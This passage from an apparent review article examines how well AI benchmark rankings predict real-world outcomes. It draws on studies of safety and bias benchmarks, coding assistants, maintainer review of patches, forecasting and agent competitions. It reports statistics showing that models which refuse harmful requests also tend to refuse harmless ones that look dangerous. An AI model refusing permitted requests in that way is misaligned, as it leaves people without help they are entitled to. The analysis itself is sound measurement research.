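### Capability labels

Excluding summarisation, which differed from the rest, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more highly than those with different labels (the difference in average rho was 0.00). The question-level results fit this pattern, as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark needed separate abilities slightly less than two reasoning benchmarks did.

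Reasoning and knowledge may still be different abilities. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, so much of the agreement between the benchmarks may come from model size, as with the single factor found after fine-tuning. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability before comparing the labels. Among models of similar strength, a reasoning benchmark might still give a buyer information that a knowledge benchmark doesn't, but its name alone is not enough reason to assume so.

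### Safety labels

Among benchmarks with the same label, the average rho was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability. Correlations for refusal, safety-detection and bias benchmarks varied widely, and many were near or below zero. The gap between safety and capability was 0.38 among models released since October 2024 and 0.21 among earlier ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad, because some concepts have several parts that don't have to correlate. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs and can be a sound measure of a baby's condition even if the signs hardly correlate. Safety may be similar, since what counts as safe depends on the task, the user and the setting.

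This defends the benchmarks but doesn't help a buyer who has results from only one. If bias has several unrelated parts, a model's rank on one part is a poor predictor of its rank on another. The buyer then needs a benchmark for the part that matters to them, and a label such as "bias" or "safety" is too broad to show which part a benchmark measures.

The clearest difference between two labels is between refusal and over-refusal. Models do well on refusal benchmarks by declining harmful requests, and on over-refusal benchmarks by answering harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The average rho between the two kinds of benchmark was −0.42, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

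A general readiness to refuse could by itself produce this pattern. The large gain of 0.062 in the question-level check doesn't rule this out, because one ability score can't describe two results that move in opposite directions. Either way, someone who picks a customer-service model by its refusal rank alone is likely to get one that turns away too many ordinary customers.

### General capability under other names

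Scores on some safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this for 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, then correlated that score with results on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

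| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Rho with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Writing replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
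| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capability. A developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher score on the ETHICS benchmark as progress in safety. They call this safetywashing, and they borrow a term from psychology, the jangle fallacy, for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names.

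For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college-admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. In their own data, the capability score accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks used to compute it, so a typical one of those benchmarks correlates with the score at about √0.708, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore track capability about as closely as an ordinary capability benchmark.

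ETHICS may still measure moral knowledge despite its high correlation with general capability, since more capable models may really know more about ethics. But a buyer who already knows how capable a model is learns little more from its ETHICS score. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a test that measured only noise would also have one.

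### What BBQ accuracy measures

The name of the most widely used bias benchmark, BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), can mislead. Its items describe two people from different social groups and ask a question that touches on a stereotype. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong, choosing from John, Maria and "not answerable". The last option is correct because the text doesn't include that information. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

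Desai and colleagues tested whether accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, belongs with the reasoning benchmarks. Its average absolute correlation with them was 0.15 higher than with the other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy ranked models more like a reasoning benchmark. An earlier analysis of HELM data had suggested this hypothesis, which makes a chance finding less likely. In the same test, OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any kind of capability benchmark.

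The bias benchmarks were an easy comparison to beat, though, because they hardly correlated with one another. A reasoning benchmark also correlates with almost anything that depends on general ability. So the result is better evidence that BBQ accuracy reflects general ability than that it reflects reasoning in particular.

The item about the gym may also be the wrong explanation for the link between BBQ and reasoning. BBQ has an ambiguous half, where the right answer is always that there isn't enough information, and a disambiguated half, where extra text gives the answer. Desai and colleagues averaged the two. Ren and colleagues had scored them separately and found that capability correlated with scores on the disambiguated half (rho = 0.77) but negatively with scores on the ambiguous half (rho = −0.37), which contains items like the one about the gym. The link with reasoning may therefore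 come mostly from the disambiguated half, which is an ordinary reading test. If so, buyers could simply look at the ambiguous half on its own.

Developers' reports seldom include much evidence about bias beyond BBQ accuracy. Desai and colleagues looked for their benchmarks in the documents published with recent models and found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6.

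### Bias tests and biased applications

Researchers had already asked whether bias tests predict what happens in an application. For word vectors, the standard measure was WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test. It can check, for instance, whether male words lie closer to career words, and female words closer to family words. For a word $w$, a list $A$ of career words and a list $B$ of family words, the association is

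$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

WEAT subtracts the average association of the female words from that of the male words and divides by the standard deviation. A score of zero means that neither group is closer to careers.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared WEAT with bias in two downstream tasks, both components of applications. One was coreference resolution, in which a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. The program is biased if it fails more often on sentences like "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming" than on the same sentences with "he". The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where a biased program might miss more of the abuse aimed at one group.

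The researchers increased or reduced the bias in the vectors by altering either the training text or the finished vectors. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in every condition, and as with the word-similarity tests, the result depended on how the systems differed. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with coreference bias for vectors trained with word2vec, but none for those trained with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with the gap in how much abuse the program caught was positive when the researchers had altered the finished vectors and negative when they had altered the text.

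Later work partly explained the failures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists drawn from the downstream tests and found a moderate to high correlation for coreference, but still little or none for hate speech. In language models, an internal measure of gender bias had correlated strongly with downstream bias when both used the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) used a different dataset for the internal measure and found a squared correlation of only 0.025.

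Both results suggest that a bias test best predicts bias in a downstream task when the test and the task share data. That limits the test's value, because someone who has the task's data can usually test for bias on it directly.

Studies of chatbots have found similar results. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short artificial tests of gender bias with three writing tasks: bedtime stories, sketches of imaginary users and exercises for English learners, each about a person in a given occupation. Of three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on every artificial test. On the writing tasks, it was the least biased in two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, although results were similar for four Google models. The writing tasks also gave conflicting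 results, so no single test could have predicted them all.

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turned BBQ items into story openings. In one, a man and a woman have left graduate school. One wants to start a family and the other has a new job, and the model decides which is which as it continues the story. Across ten models, bias scores on BBQ had no positive relationship with bias in the stories, in English or Korean. In English, however, the story scores ranged only from 0.10 to 0.18, and one model's score had an uncertainty of 0.07, so noise could have hidden a modest relationship.

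A lack of bias in the downstream task can have the same effect. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested how eight recent models treat Chilean surnames. When forced to guess, nearly all of the models linked elite surnames to prestigious schools and universities. But when they scored applications that were identical except for the surname, five of the eight treated elite and common surnames almost identically. The correlation between the two measures was 0.20 (95% interval about −0.59 to 0.79). The decisions showed so little bias that no test could have ranked the models reliably by it.

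### The effect of the scoring format

A benchmark's scores can depend more on how it produces them than on what it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues compared race and gender bias scores from several benchmarks. The average rho between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same category from different benchmarks. A model's rank on BBQ's gender questions therefore predicted its rank on BBQ's race questions much better than it predicted the model's rank for gender bias on another benchmark. Campbell and Fiske described the same problem in questionnaires.

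The researchers also sorted the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by format: multiple choice, written answers that a program matches to a key, and written answers that a language model judges. They then ran a regression over all pairs of benchmarks to estimate how much a shared format and a shared concept each raised the correlation. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they used only two formats, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient was 0.526 for format and slightly negative for concept.

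However, these data can hardly separate format from concept. Every judged benchmark in the comparison tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, has no judge. When format is defined as judged or unjudged, every pair of benchmarks that shares a concept but not a format therefore includes that one. It grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the other refusal tests, which supports the researchers' reading. But choosing the safer of two options is also a different task from declining a request, so format may not be the whole reason.

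Ren and colleagues provide a cleaner example, in which the questions and answers stay the same and only the formula changes. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. For a model that always states confidence $c$ and is right with frequency $p$, a simple version is

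$$\text{Brier} = (p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term concerns calibration. A model that gives its answers 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model with 85% confidence that is right 95% of the time is less well calibrated, but it scores a better 0.0575 because it is more accurate. On MMLU, rankings by Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while rankings by a measure based on the first term alone correlated at 0.20. The Brier score is therefore a poor way to compare models when the user needs one whose confidence reflects how likely it is to be right.

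### Two benchmarks for the same cybersecurity task

Benchmarks can rank models differently even when they test the same narrow task. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Two of these, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, test how well models rate the severity of software flaws and name the group behind an attack. Kendall's tau-b between their rankings was 0.29 for rating flaws and 0.24 for naming attackers. Without ties, the two benchmarks would have ordered about 64% and 62% of model pairs the same way.

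With ten models, the 95% intervals run from roughly −0.23 to 0.68 and from −0.28 to 0.65. The true agreement could be fairly good or absent. But Berriche and colleagues also found specific causes in the scoring:

- **Direction.** CTI-Bench reports the average error in severity ratings, so lower is better, while AthenaBench converts it into a percentage where higher is better. Anyone who overlooks this will read one ranking upside down.
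- **Partial credit.** One of CTI-Bench's scores for naming attackers gives credit for related groups, while AthenaBench marks each answer simply right or wrong.
- **Aliases.** APT28 and Fancy Bear are two names for the same group of hackers, and the benchmarks treat such names differently.

Some of the largest errors came from answers the scoring program couldn't read. On another CTI-Bench task, the program could read only two of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, and the program ignored the rest, so the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given it 0.2%. With a better way of reading its answers, the model scored 70.9%.

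The researchers then reran all eight benchmarks with the same questions but consistent prompts, settings and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU's computer-security questions, the old and new rankings were negatively correlated (rho = −0.47), and all four models specialised in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. A buyer could have chosen one of them for a high rank that came from the test's settings.

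Berriche and colleagues also report that one component explains 95% of the variation across the 23 tasks in these benchmarks, and conclude that most tasks capture the same broad ability. By their description, though, they standardised the scores within each model, so the figure may mean only that all ten models scored high and low on the same tasks. That could be true even if the tasks ranked the models differently.

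Their version accepts answers with superficial formatting errors because none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test formatting, but they don't present these settings as the only correct ones. Accepting such errors suits an analyst who reads the answers. A company that feeds the answers into another program may prefer a ranking that penalises models for ignoring the required format, if it uses the same format as the benchmark.

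## Benchmark rankings and results in real use

Nearly all the downstream tasks so far have been test sets. In the main exception, the Llama 2 study, paid raters compared prepared conversations. Fewer studies measure what people do with a model in their own work, or what happens in the world after a model makes a prediction. These studies compare few models, and only some were designed to test a benchmark ranking.

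### Developers' choices between code completions

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a free extension they built for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The extension shows a developer two suggested continuations of the code, one above the other, each from a different model. The developer can press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignore both and keep typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

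The extension put the two suggestions in random order and waited until both were ready, so a model could not win by being faster. Chi and colleagues then ranked the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

A lead of 0.2 in strength means winning 55% of votes. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest, with Codestral close behind. The next five models had similar strengths, and the last two trailed.

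The ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking. Its correlations with three static coding benchmarks were 0.10 (LiveBench), −0.15 (LiveCodeBench) and −0.10 (BigCodeBench). Some models were missing from some of the rankings, so the table gives 95% intervals for both eight and ten shared models, calculated with Fisher's transformation.

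| Compared with | Rho | Interval, eight models | Interval, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 0.62 | −0.18 to 0.93 | −0.04 to 0.90 |
| Chatbot Arena, general | 0.48 | −0.36 to 0.89 | −0.24 to 0.86 |
| Highest static benchmark | 0.10 | −0.67 to 0.76 | −0.58 to 0.70 |
| Lowest static benchmark | −0.15 | −0.78 to 0.64 | −0.72 to 0.55 |

The intervals all include zero and overlap widely. Overlap doesn't prove that two correlations are equal, but even the largest gap, between 0.62 and −0.15, isn't statistically significant in a rough test that treats the correlations as independent. The gap is about 1.3 standard errors with eight models and 1.6 with ten, below the usual threshold of 1.96. An exact test would also need the correlation between the two benchmarks. These data can't rule out that a static benchmark predicts developers' choices as well as Chatbot Arena does.

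Two features of the comparison also tend to lower all the correlations. The ten models were all among the best available, which narrows the range of performance, and the order of the middle five is partly noise, which no benchmark could predict.

### Why developers' choices might differ from benchmark scores

Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlations to differences in tasks and data. The three static benchmarks each use one programming language, while the study's users wrote in 103. Benchmark problems often come from programming competitions, but algorithm design made up only 18% of the users' work. The rest included web pages, server code and machine learning. Users also often needed code that fits between existing lines, which is called infilling. Only 2.6% of the coding questions on Chatbot Arena involve infilling, and only 40% include any code.

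To test this explanation, they split the votes by type of task and by programming language, then recalculated how often each model beat each other model. Twenty-eight of the 90 win rates differed by more than about 17 percentage points between algorithm problems and web or server code, but only six differed by that much between Python and other languages. If the type of task affects which model people prefer and the language hardly matters, the weakness of a benchmark of Python competition problems lies more in its choice of problems than in its use of Python.

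Part of that difference could be noise. Each pair of models received an average of 258 votes, of which about 46 (18%) were on algorithm problems, so a win rate on those problems has a standard error of roughly 7 points. A few changes of 17 points would occur by chance, though probably not 28.

Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Coder ranked higher on the static benchmarks than with users. Chi and colleagues suspect that small models have been overexposed to competition-style problems. The same concern led Zhang and colleagues to fine-tune every model before comparing them, but nobody has tested it directly in this case.

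The software around a model also affects its performance. Chat models are poor at infilling because they learned to write from left to right, and many of their errors were duplicated lines or bad formatting. Chi and colleagues had the models repeat some of the surrounding code, then removed the repeated code from the output. On a separate infilling test, this raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 7.4% to 49% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 56.1% to 73.0%. The same ten models could easily rank differently in a coding tool without this fix.

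### Programmers' preferences and programmers' speed

The median vote in Copilot Arena came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is enough time to see which one looks better but not to find out whether it works. An earlier experiment measured both preference and speed and found that the two didn't match.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no assistance, and the others had one of seven models. The models were of four types, listed here from lowest to highest benchmark performance: CodeLlama 7B, CodeLlama 34B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The first three types came in two versions, one that completed code and one that answered questions in a chat window.

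Programmers without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The average was 78 seconds lower with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds lower with CodeLlama 34B and 60 seconds lower with GPT-4o, but 10 seconds higher with CodeLlama 7B. Only the GPT-3.5 saving was statistically significant. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people finished.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that better benchmark performance increases productivity, though not proportionally. The weakest model was the least useful. But across the four model types, the rank correlation (rho) between benchmark performance and time saved is only 0.4, because GPT-4o came third in time saved. If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of a correlation at least that high would be nine in 24. The comparison with GPT-4o is also doubtful, because it had only a chat version and the researchers tested it later, outside the random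 assignment.

The evidence that gains in speed were out of proportion to gains in benchmark score is also uncertain. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and its users were 22.8% faster than the 7B version's users (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster (−11.2% to 24.6%). The intervals overlap, so the true gains in speed could be equal. Still, GPT-3.5's 85% higher score came with at most a modest increase in speed.

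The models helped people least with the kind of problem that HumanEval contains. Assistance cut the time people spent on data-manipulation tasks by 26.3% but increased the time they spent on algorithm problems, which came from HumanEval, by 11.4%.

Programmers accepted 5% of CodeLlama 34B's suggestions, compared with 9% of CodeLlama 7B's and 15% of GPT-3.5's, yet CodeLlama 34B's users were much faster than CodeLlama 7B's. Users complained that the 34B model's completions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the others'. This mismatch between acceptance and speed comes from only three models and might not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to treat votes for code suggestions as a measure of productivity.

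### Trials with thirteen models

Two randomised trials covered more models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train the model made translators 12.3% faster, raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and increased their earnings per minute by 16.1%.

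In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) ran a similar trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again using 13 models. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time per task by 6.3%. Each later year of model release cut it by 8%, which reflects better methods as well as more compute.

Neither trial tested a benchmark ranking, since the predictors were compute and release date. But they provide a baseline for judging how much a benchmark improves predictions beyond what compute and release date already offer.

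The trials also have too few people per group to rank individual models by usefulness, though they can reveal a trend across all the models. Splitting 500 people evenly among 13 models and a control group puts about 36 in each group, and splitting 300 puts about 21.

In the second trial, the quality of the models' work rose with training compute when they did the tasks by themselves. When people used the models, the quality of the finished work stayed flat from weaker to stronger models, although people with any model did better than people with none. Merali suggests that users stop once the work is good enough. The bonus scheme may have encouraged this, because it paid the same for any grade from 5 to 7 out of 7. If Merali is right, a benchmark that tests models alone could rank their output correctly, but the differences would disappear from the finished work. Quality did rise with compute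 in the translation trial, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

Access to a model also helped much less with tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as building a chart and emailing it. But the participants had only a basic chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how useful today's agents would be for that work.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

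SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a patch (changes to the code), and automated tests check whether it fixes the problem. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five models, without telling them who or what had written each one (METR, 2026).

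The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, approval rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average.

If the gap were the same size for every model, the ranking would not change. One can check whether it did change using METR's estimates of each model's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time.

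| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |

The same model ranks first by both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie for last. Rho between the two columns of time horizons is 0.46 across five models, with an interval from −0.73 to 0.96. The horizons are also rough estimates because the tasks vary too little in length.

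The top three models had similar results, passing the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems. But the maintainers found that GPT-5's patches were more likely to fail on code quality, which the tests don't measure, for instance by ignoring a project's conventions. That difference matters to a team that has to maintain the code, but not to someone who only needs it to work.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If so, a team that gives its model clear instructions might see a ranking closer to the benchmark's. METR says people can still use benchmarks to compare models, but it objects to taking a score of 60% to mean that a model can resolve 60% of real problems.

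### Forecasting which ventures will raise money

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models predict which of two technology projects would raise more money on Kickstarter. The 30 projects in the study were still raising money, so nobody could have known the outcome in advance. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons, and the number of comparisons a project won determined its rank. A model's accuracy was Spearman's rho between its ranking and the amounts the projects finally raised, which ranged from $10 to $481,926.

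The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rho of 0.74, and most of the GPT-5 models had values between 0.67 and 0.71. The best of three MBA-trained investors had a rho of 0.45. Csaszar and colleagues then regressed accuracy on benchmark scores for 19 models. When a regression uses only one benchmark, the square root of $R^2$ is Pearson's r, and Fisher's transformation gives a confidence interval for r.

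| Benchmark | $R^2$ | Pearson's r | 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 0.040 | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.323 | 0.57 | 0.15 to 0.81 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.092 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.67 |

Only Humanity's Last Exam has a significant relationship with accuracy (p ≈ 0.01), and the relationship remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for three benchmarks. Csaszar and colleagues infer that forecasting depends on combining ideas from different fields, which they think this benchmark tests, rather than on factual knowledge or programming. They call the analysis exploratory, and it isn't strong enough to support that inference.

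The 19 models come from six developers. Five are versions of GPT-5, and three of those are the same model at different reasoning settings. Apart from the smallest, GPT-5 Nano, these versions ranked the projects in much the same way, so they add little independent evidence. The effective number of independent observations is between six and 19. If it were six, r would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant. GPT-5 also wrote the project summaries that all the models read, which might have given the GPT-5 versions an advantage.

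The intervals for the three benchmarks overlap a great deal, so there is little evidence that Humanity's Last Exam is a better predictor than the other two. The 12 models that scored above 10% on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 10.5% to 26.5% on that benchmark but only from 83% to 88% on MMLU-Pro, which made it harder to distinguish between them using MMLU-Pro. Its weak result may therefore reflect saturation rather than the kind of knowledge it tests.

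The choice of benchmark matters to a buyer, who has to use the scores as they are. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest MMLU-Pro score of the 19 models, but the Claude models were among the least accurate forecasters. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting led on Humanity's Last Exam and was among the most accurate.

Noise in the outcome lowers the correlations for all three benchmarks. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the forecasts on 26 other projects, and the two rankings of the models correlated at only 0.54. If 0.54 is the reliability of the forecasting ranking, even a perfect benchmark would be expected to correlate with that ranking at no more than √0.54, or 0.73. The observed 0.57 is therefore fairly close to the maximum. Thirty projects were enough to separate good forecasters from bad ones, but not to identify the best of the leading models.

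### Ranking agents by how well their scores carry over

An agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan, call tools and act over many steps. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose ranking agents by predictive validity, the correlation between their ranks on a benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it, instead of by average benchmark score. They suggest three tests, in order of difficulty: new tasks of the same kind, tasks about a different type of equipment, and reworded tasks with irrelevant details added.

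A correlation of this kind belongs to a whole ranking and not to any one agent, so the proposal also needs a score for each agent $c$:

$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar{Y}_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar{Y}_c$ is the agent's average score, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ is the spread of the middle half of its scores on individual tasks. An agent with a slightly lower average could rank higher if its results were steadier. Nobody has yet chosen the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ or shown that the score predicts anything.

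The main evidence that current rankings don't predict performance on new tasks comes from a competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Teams developed their agents against 11 public tasks, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar equipment. The rho between public and hidden scores was 0.69 in the planning track, over 20 teams, and −0.13 in the execution track, over 13 teams, with a bootstrap interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution track.

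Every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, and could change only the code around it, so the competition can't show whether a benchmark ranks models correctly. The hidden tasks are also another test set, so they don't measure performance in real use.

Eleven tasks are too few to rank similar teams. Each task is worth about 9 percentage points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. The public leader solved eight public tasks and five hidden ones, while two other teams solved five public tasks and seven hidden ones. At the average score of about 54%, the standard error on 11 tasks is 15 points. If the teams' true abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation between two such tests would be only 100/(100 + 225), or 0.31, even if skill on the public tasks carried over perfectly to the hidden ones.

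*Beyond Static Leaderboards* lists conditions under which its authors would give up their position, including rankings that carry over with a rho of 0.85 or more. Small, noisy tests will nearly always produce a rho below 0.85, whether or not the agents' skills carry over, which weakens this test of the proposal. The authors call the execution result only suggestive. They also acknowledge that they have run no experiment of their own and have no data linking any of these rankings to outcomes in factories, such as false alarms or how often operators overrule an agent.

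The competition's ranking also depended on a scoring error. One part of the final score was supposed to count for 10%, but the organisers recorded it on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other parts on a scale from 0 to 100, so it counted for almost nothing. Patel and colleagues found that correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place.

### Conversations that end in a sale

Companies often judge a chatbot by having a language model grade its conversations for qualities such as empathy. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether such grades predict sales. They used data from a Chinese matchmaking company that sells subscriptions to parents looking for partners for their adult children. A language model graded seven qualities of 60 conversations between parents and human sales staff. Company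 records showed which 25 conversations had led to a payment.

The average grade correlated with payment at a rho of 0.27. Of the seven qualities, finding out what the parent needed had the strongest correlation (0.37), followed by judging when to move the sale along (0.35). Remembering earlier parts of the conversation had almost none (0.02). Chen and colleagues conclude that weighting all seven equally dilutes the useful ones. But with only 60 conversations, the intervals for the highest and lowest correlations are roughly 0.12 to 0.57 and −0.24 to 0.28, so the differences between qualities are uncertain. New weights raised the overall correlation to 0.35, but the researchers chose them using the same 60 conversations.

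The sample size is the number of conversations, not the number of models. The study tests whether a grading scheme identifies successful conversations. A scheme that does this could still rank chatbots badly, for example by ranking a chatbot too high because it asks all the right questions, even though parents don't trust it with their money.

In an earlier pilot, higher grades went with fewer sales, but this correlation was misleading. The pilot mixed five human conversations, all from completed sales, with ten by the company's AI agent, none of which had led to a sale, so the correlation mostly reflected whether a human or the AI was selling. In the later sample of human conversations, higher grades went with more sales.

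### Why few studies compare many models

Measuring people's work takes a lot of people. In the RealHumanEval experiment, the average time per task was 358 seconds with a standard deviation of 153. Suppose that is the spread between programmers, and that one model makes them 8% faster than another, about the gain from a year of progress in Merali's second trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study needs

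$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 153^2}{(0.08 \times 358)^2} \approx 450$$

programmers for each model. Comparing ten models at that precision would take 4,500, more than 18 times as many as Mozannar and colleagues recruited. Testing ten models on another benchmark takes no participants at all.

Most researchers have studied one model at a time. Mozannar and colleagues list 12 earlier studies of programmers working with language models, one with 1,974 participants, and each study used only one model. Such studies can show whether an assistant helps, but they can't check a benchmark ranking because that requires comparing at least two models.

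The studies that compared more models used outcomes that were easier to collect. Copilot Arena's users were unpaid but got access to the models, and each vote took seconds. The Kickstarter forecasts needed no human users, and the projects closed within about a month. Sales and accepted patches are harder to observe, and some products can't be included at all. Chi and colleagues had to leave out GitHub Copilot, the best-known coding assistant, because outsiders have no direct access to the model behind it.

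Models also go out of date while researchers are still collecting results. Mozannar and colleagues started with six models and added GPT-4o when it came out. By 2025, Chi and colleagues described the original six as no longer state of the art, and left user studies out of their comparison of rankings because these are hard to keep current. The newest model in METR's review was about six months old when the results appeared. A benchmark's developers can add a new model within days, so buyers comparing the latest models will usually have benchmark scores long before anyone has measured how useful the models are.

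## How to design a new test of a benchmark

Suppose a company receives thousands of customer complaints a month and wants a language model to summarise them, so that staff can deal with each one without reading it in full. A public summarisation benchmark ranks the five models the company is considering. To find out whether it can rely on that ranking, the company has to state the decision, choose a downstream measure, choose the systems, fix the analysis in advance, measure the noise, compute the results and report them.

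### The decision and the downstream measure

The company might use the benchmark to cut thirty models to a shortlist, or to pick a single model. For a shortlist, the benchmark only has to rank the weak models near the bottom, even if its order at the top is close to random. The company should also write down how much worse than the best model it would accept its choice being, for example two points.

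To measure downstream performance, a staff member could read only a model's summary of a customer's complaint, then decide what the customer wants and which team should handle it. A colleague who has read the full complaint would mark the decision right or wrong, and the model's score would be the percentage of right decisions. A fluent summary that leaves out the customer's request for a refund would get no credit.

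ROUGE is a cheaper measure, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. But it is uncertain how well ROUGE measures quality. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared it with human ratings of 16 summarisation models. For the version that counts pairs of words, the 95% interval for Kendall's tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE could rank anywhere from 8% to 55% of model pairs in the wrong order. If the company used ROUGE as its downstream measure, it would learn only whether the benchmark predicts ROUGE scores.

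If several outcomes matter, such as correct decisions and reading time, the one with the largest scale will dominate an average of the raw numbers. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) recommend ranking the systems on each measure and adding up the ranks. This removes the problem of scale but discards the size of the gaps between systems, which a buyer needs to know. It is simpler to name one main measure and report the others separately.

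### Which systems, and how many

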